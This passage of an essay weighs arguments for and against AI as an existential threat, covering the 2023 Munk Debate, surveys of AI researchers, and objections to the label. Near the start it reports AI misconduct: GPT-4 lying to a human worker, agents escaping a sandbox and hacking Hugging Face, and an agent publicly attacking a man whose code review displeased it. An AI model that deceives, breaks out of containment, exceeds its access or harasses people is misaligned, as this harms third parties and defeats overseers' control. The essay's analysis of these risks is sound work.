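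Mitchell was right that the press had exaggerated GPT-4's independence, but she went too far when she said that the human was doing everything, because GPT-4 came up with the lie.

By 2026, agents no longer needed a researcher to operate the browser. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, which their makers hadn't intended. MishTalk's *AI Bot Gets Mad at Human for Rejecting Its Code* quotes a press report of a smaller case, in which an agent publicly criticised a man named Shambaugh and apologised several hours later. The agent said it had a "relentless drive" to fix open-source software, and it was unclear who, if anyone, had given it that mission.

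Mitchell has not changed her view of what these systems are. In September 2025 she accused the columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" and argued that training data could explain supposed cases of chatbots pursuing hidden agendas (The Decoder, *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*). In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, she wrote in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that an LLM has "no self-generated desires or motivations". The essay does not estimate the risk of extinction.

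She may well be right about desires, but Bengio's argument requires only that an agent have a goal, and people supply one whenever they give it a task. Explaining where a behaviour came from also doesn't make it harmless. GPT-4 presumably learned to make excuses from human writing, but the worker still solved the puzzle.

Holbo (2023), in *Do As Do Does, Part Deux*, argues that death by "mere mindless mimicry" would be no better than death by a machine that meant it, but that a mimic without real desires is harder to predict. A chatbot that imitates a schemer in one conversation may stop in the next, whereas a system with a lasting aim would keep scheming. This supports Mitchell's case, but less so as agents spend longer on a single task.

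### What machines don't learn from text

Mitchell also doubted that a system could learn to understand the world from text alone. People have bodies, and from infancy they act on the world to see how it works. Much of what they learn this way is not in Wikipedia. On stage she used this point against the rogue AI scenario. According to Video Highlight, she called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than humans in all respects but lacks common sense. A machine that smart would know that people who ask it to fix climate change don't want it to wipe them out.

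Byrnes, whose critique of LeCun's architecture appeared the same year, answered that "common sense" covers two different things: knowing that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowing that it's bad to murder a friend and take his belongings. An intelligent sociopath knows the rule about murder but has no motivation to follow it. A superintelligence could likewise understand exactly what people meant and do something else. The sociopath example shows only that this is possible. Byrnes also claims that AI will turn out this way unless somebody finds new technical ideas, and that claim needs a separate argument.

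Another difficulty comes from Mitchell's own recent work on "jagged intelligence", a term for AI that is excellent at some problems and surprisingly bad at similar ones. In her example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. Their size is irrelevant, so the answer is 190. Apple researchers found that irrelevant details like this made AI models do substantially worse. AI has since proved major conjectures, so the result is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do, but Mitchell's general point about unevenness may still hold.

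If it does, it is evidence against an imminent superintelligence but also a reason to worry. Her argument on stage was about a machine that beats people at everything. A jagged system could be very good at breaking into computers but poor at judging what its user would have wanted, and it could do great damage without being superintelligent.

### Resilience and misuse

Griffiths asked Mitchell which of her opponents' scenarios was the most credible. She said that bad actors were "the only plausible one", and that even they would not destroy humanity. She works on complex systems, which she described as fragile but also resilient. An attacker has to get through many layers of institutions and technology. On stage she added that terrorists could already learn online how to make weapons.

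The protection the layers give depends on the number of attacks. Suppose there are four layers, each of which independently stops 90% of attempts, so one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If AI makes attacks so easy that people try 10,000 times, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If defenders also use AI, and each layer then stops 99% of attempts, the chance that any of the same 10,000 attempts succeeds falls to about 1 in 10,000. Even a successful attack might fall far short of killing everyone.

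In his conversation with Mitchell, Narayanan said that automated tools for finding software flaws had often helped defenders more than attackers, because developers can fix bugs before releasing a program. Biology may be less favourable to defenders, since protecting people from a disease is harder than fixing a website.

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan returned to the subject in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities, which is close to Mitchell's present view of AI as a "normal technology". But they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. Mitchell had offered resilience as a reason not to expect an existential threat. If it is as neglected as Kapoor and his colleagues think, people need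 to build more of it before relying on it that heavily. Mitchell did expect governments to help, and told Griffiths she was "very optimistic" about their attempts at regulation.

She also rejected the idea that people would gradually hand over their decisions to machines. She saw no evidence that AI would soon be autonomous enough to replace every aspect of what people do. A good example from her 2026 essay is Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, there was a shortage of radiologists. Tegmark's timing was doubtful as well. He told Griffiths that many people thought superhuman intelligence might be two years away or less, and it had not arrived by June 2025. Still, people could lose control by delegating only the decisions that matter most, even if AI did not replace every aspect of their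 work.

### LeCun against Mitchell

The opponents of the motion disagreed about whether superintelligence was coming. LeCun expected people to build it and to keep it safe through careful engineering, as they had with turbojets, and by not giving it a drive to dominate. Mitchell wouldn't guess what AI might be like in 500 years, but she saw no sign that superintelligence would arrive in the foreseeable future. One speaker likened the debaters to a crew sailing towards a waterfall, in which Bengio warned that the waterfall lay ahead, Mitchell doubted that it existed, and LeCun thought the crew would work out what to do when they got closer.

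A listener can combine the two arguments, because losing control of a superintelligence requires both that somebody builds one and that the safeguards fail. But to call the risk negligible, the listener has to be almost certain that at least one of the arguments is right. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance would be left with a 25% chance of losing control. Someone 90% persuaded by Mitchell that superintelligence won't be built, and 90% persuaded by LeCun that it would be safe, would still be left with a 1% chance.

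Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk…*, suspected that the disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell helped their side, because LeCun looked moderate next to Mitchell. He does public outreach on AI risk and calls himself "heavily biased" in favour of the motion. His table of the four speakers' positions is partisan, and some of its entries are his inferences. In the table, Tegmark puts the risk above 10%, LeCun considers it about as likely as an asteroid wiping us out, and Mitchell considers it negligible.

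The table originally gave Bengio's estimate as 10 to 50%. Bengio wrote in the comments that this was the probability of superhuman AI, not of an existential catastrophe. He had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety work. Von Wendt corrected the entry.

### Talking past each other

Byrnes also supported the motion, but he thought both sides had argued badly, and he listed the ways they had talked past each other. In one case, LeCun claimed there was no existential risk because engineers would prevent it, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would prevent it. Byrnes compared this to a city where an outside observer can say that fires rarely spread between districts, while the fire chief, whose work stops them from spreading, thinks about the danger constantly. Bengio made a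 similar point on stage when he said that proposing a solution means admitting there is a problem.

The speakers also strayed from the motion, which had no date and didn't mention language models. All four argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it. Byrnes noted that a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would already be an existential threat today. He blamed his own side too, particularly Bengio for seeming to concede that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years.

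At other times they argued about policy, although a person can think a risk is large and still oppose a particular law. Byrnes himself weakly opposed a ban on large training runs. He accused both sides of trying to create a mood as well as make a case. He also objected to Mitchell's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because that complaint depends on the motion being false.

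The deepest disagreement was about evidence. Mitchell wanted claims about AI's dangers to rest on empirical data, and compared limiting AI because of speculation to limiting vaccines because of speculation. Byrnes asked his readers to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer every year. He argued that it would be absurd to call the danger negligible, even though nobody would have a validated model of what the aliens might do.

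Mitchell could reply that nobody has seen a superintelligence. Bengio answered on stage that people could see machines improving, which made the worry unlike a belief in a teapot floating between Jupiter and Saturn. The evidence of improvement is far stronger in 2026 than it was then. It makes superintelligence easier to take seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would lose control of it.

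### The vote

The audience voted by scanning a QR code. At the start, 67% were for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths tried a show of hands, provisionally called the debate a draw and promised to email ticket-buyers a ballot. Von Wendt counted the raised hands he could see behind the stage and found almost a tie.

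| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| Result as first shown | 61% | 39% |
| Final tally | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports 4 points, probably because of rounding. For example, shares of 67.4% and 63.6% differ by 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the difference is 3 if the shares are rounded first.

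A few days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The figures don't establish that, because people could have switched in both directions. If 100 people out of 1,000 stop supporting the motion and 70 others start supporting it, the net swing is 3 points, but 170 people have changed their minds.

It's also possible that nobody changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 voters kept their original views, 670 for the motion and 330 against. If 70% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents answered the email, the organisers would receive 469 votes for and 264 against, or 64% to 36%. Uneven replies could also hide a large shift. If support in the hall had fallen to 57%, and 80% of supporters but only 60% of opponents replied, the result would again be 64%.

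Uneven response to the email could explain the swing more easily than the majority for the motion. If the hall had been evenly divided, supporters would have had to answer at about 1.8 times the rate of opponents to produce that result. Most of the audience probably sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the end, as they had at the beginning. But people who bought tickets to a debate about AI as an existential threat may have been more worried than the general public. Their votes also can't settle a technical question on which Bengio and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, disagreed.

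## What the skeptics object to in the label "existential risk"

Most objections to the label "existential risk" concern how people use it and who gains. Even where the skeptics are right that people use it misleadingly or for their own benefit, AI might still be able to cause human extinction. A company that sells burglar alarms profits when people fear burglars, and it may exaggerate the danger, but burglaries still happen. Conversely, an honest academic with nothing to sell may warn of a danger that doesn't exist.

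### Science fiction

Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, told the French newspaper Libération in October 2026 that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term". *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) records that he wouldn't call the concept absurd and thought society sometimes needs to talk about far-fetched things, but he objected to such talk becoming the dominant discourse, which he called "very, very harmful". Jordan has complained about the field's vocabulary since 2019, when he warned against the term "artificial intelligence". In his view people found that AI "wasn't enough", so they moved on to AGI and then to superintelligence.

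A technical-sounding name like "superintelligence" can make a guess look like a finding, and nobody has built such a machine. But an idea's popularity in fiction is poor evidence against it, since novelists wrote about voyages to the Moon long before engineers made one possible.

Jordan also blamed the people who spread the worry. He said many of the young people who discuss it in Silicon Valley "aren't really engineers", come from philosophy or the humanities, and have never built products for real people. That description doesn't fit Coxon, whom Cerf had asked him about and who had trained models for a living, and it fits Hinton and Bengio even less. Jordan treated Bengio as a partial exception because Bengio works directly on safety, but he rejected Hinton's reasoning outright. As Jordan tells it, Hinton thinks that researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it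 in silicon, that many copies could then pool what they learn, and that their abilities would grow exponentially into superintelligence. Jordan said none of these steps was credible.

At least one of them is fairly ordinary, since companies already train large models by running many copies on different data and combining the results. The claim about the brain is much more doubtful, but the argument about instrumental goals doesn't depend on it.

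### What AI researchers believe

Surveys of AI researchers would find very little concern if only outsiders took the danger seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

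| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines turned this survey result into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered disempowerment, which people might survive, so the answers don't give a probability for extinction alone. The skeptics' complaint about the label is fair here, because news coverage easily turns "existential" into "extinction".

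The medians are also hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the answers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

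Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

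In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers a different criticism, that worried researchers were more eager to reply. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. Activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

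Researchers' forecasts of AI progress have been poor. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, but it took about three. This error shows that they underestimated AI's progress, but not whether they also underestimated the danger.

A larger survey seems at first to support Jordan. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% alignment and control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a much more normal technology than the public debate suggests.

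The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% might still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Someone who most fears a terrorist using AI to design a virus could be counted under malicious use.

Neither survey reached most of the people it was meant to represent. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited. Self-selection can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a public event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of Grace's first question.

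Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 9% of them from AI safety researchers. Respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which is reasonable, since a person can find the warnings exaggerated and still want somebody to work on the problem.

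Field also found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about instrumental goals. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and he suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Unfamiliarity also can't explain the skepticism of LeCun or Ng, who have been answering the argument for years. Jordan could also point out that the safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less than their colleagues about the machine learning concepts Field tested.

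These surveys do show that some people who work in AI share the worry. Grace makes a modest claim of this kind, that the public could have taken comfort if nobody working in AI had been concerned, but some were. The surveys collect guesses, though, and no quantity of guesses can show whether 5% is close to the right number.

### Marketing

Mitchell told Griffiths before the Munk Debate that it was "great marketing" for a company to call its AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Constantin reports that LeCun considers such warnings bad marketing. Each could be right about a different audience. An investor may conclude that the product is extraordinarily powerful, while a hospital choosing software may wonder why it should buy from a company that fears its own product.

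The disagreement affects what we can infer about a company's motives from its warnings. If Mitchell is right, a company has a commercial reason to issue them whether or not it believes them. But if the warnings drive away business, as LeCun argues, the simplest explanation for repeating them is that the company believes them.

LeCun's description of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as "deluded" rather than dishonest fits the second view. He blames much of the trouble on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they will do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI risk. He called it "super toxic" and said its followers inside AI companies suffer from a "paranoia" that leads to poor decisions. He also pointed out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder linked to the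 movement. Dario Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

These connections may help explain how some people came to believe in the danger, but they can't show that the belief is false. They do make the sources supporting it less independent of one another. Open Philanthropy also helped fund AI Impacts, the organisation behind Grace's survey, so the survey, the funder and the company don't count as three separate confirmations.

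LeCun has also made the opposite accusation. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he told people not to listen to AI chief executives, because they have "a vested interest" in making their own products seem powerful. He was talking mainly about predictions of mass unemployment. The charge is more convincing there than for warnings of extinction, because an employer might buy a system that can replace staff, but the risk that it will kill everyone is not a reason to buy it.

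Jordan expects publicly traded AI companies to use the danger as an excuse, telling shareholders that they missed a quarterly target because they were saving humanity. The warnings would then be useful to them even if they put customers off.

All these accounts are hard to reconcile with the dates, because the fear is older than the companies that may exploit it. Tegmark reminded Griffiths that Alan Turing wrote in 1951 about machines gradually taking control. Ng's Mars comparison, which also predates OpenAI and Anthropic, was a reply to people who were already worried. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also offers a simpler explanation for the investment boom than talk of doom, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

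### Pulling up the ladder

In his 2023 Senate statement, Ng accused large companies of hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new entrants. If a law required safety tests that cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford them, but a start-up with $3 million in revenue would have to close.

Ng saw the same strategy in the warnings that followed Coxon's resignation. Constantin reports that The Next Web investigated the posts and found that people were imitating each other rather than coordinating. Within days, tech workers were jokingly copying the format, with absurd lines in place of the one about extinction. The Next Web's finding counts against an organised publicity campaign on social media, but it is much weaker evidence about lobbying, which companies do in private.

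The theory must also explain why people with no AI company to protect share the worry. Tegmark told Griffiths that AI companies' promises to regulate themselves reminded him of the tobacco industry, and he wanted an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration. The pause he had called for would have stopped the largest developers. Mitchell observed that companies ask for regulation but sometimes lobby against it.

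But a sincere warning can still favour the incumbents. A campaigner who fears extinction may ask for licences that only the largest companies can afford, and a pause would preserve the current leaders' advantage. Ng's objection is therefore most useful for judging particular rules. A rule that applied only to the most expensive training runs would spare most start-ups, though it could still restrict the large open-weight models that many of them build on.

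Two recent decisions by Anthropic fit poorly with the ladder theory. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Both measures give competitors time to catch up without restricting them.

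But the delay is a small sacrifice. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In October, Jordan had dismissed AI companies' calls for regulation as "theater" from people who "know they're going to keep going", and a six-week delay is compatible with his view. The pause in releases is better evidence of sincerity, because a company that holds back a finished product gives up sales.

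The skeptics have interests of their own. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, benefits if customers decide that LLMs are a dead end, and his former employer, Meta, was giving away open-weight models that strict rules might have restricted. Ng runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI startups. These interests don't make the skeptics wrong about extinction, and both they and the people they accuse deserve to have their arguments judged on the merits.

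### Distraction from present harms

Van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." These critics' concerns include discrimination, invasions of privacy and the treatment of workers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about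 benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, when it should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

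One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses in the study, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against 0.05). The larger third experiment found no such effect, and its estimate was slightly positive, at 0.11.

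The title is a little too strong for the data. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The participants read a few headlines and answered questions immediately afterwards, whereas newspaper readers have seen such headlines for years. Participants could also rate every problem as serious, but a research funder with one grant to award or a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

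Constantin reports that Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, including cyberattacks, disinformation, major accidents, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also lists loss of control, including models that copy themselves. This shows that legislators could take up loss of control without dropping the nearer risks. Constantin's claim that Europe thereby settled the argument in law goes too far, because a recital explains a law's purpose and can't establish that a danger is real or that officials will divide their time sensibly.

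Talk of extinction may also compete less successfully for attention than its critics assume. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long. They find that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more.

### Frightening people

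LeCun also objects to the warnings' effect on people who believe them. In the May 2026 interview, he said a small proportion of high school students were "actually kind of depressed" because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Jordan and Ng share his worry about the effect on young people.

Angelo found no research on how warnings about jobs affect high school students. The nearest evidence is a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Angelo links this partly to the shortage of entry-level jobs that many of them expect, but the poll doesn't distinguish that fear from the fear of extinction. LeCun may well still be right, because he claimed only that a small proportion of students were affected, and some teenagers have very likely lost sleep over respected scientists saying that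 everyone might die.

That distress is a harm even if the warnings are accurate, and the people who issue them should take it into account. It's a good reason not to present a guess as a forecast, and to explain that "existential risk" includes outcomes other than extinction. But it doesn't justify keeping quiet about a danger they believe is real, just as a patient's distress doesn't justify a doctor hiding a diagnosis. LeCun advised students to go to college anyway and not to abandon a field they enjoy. Even on Hubinger's estimate, that could easily be sound advice, since most students would probably still need a career.
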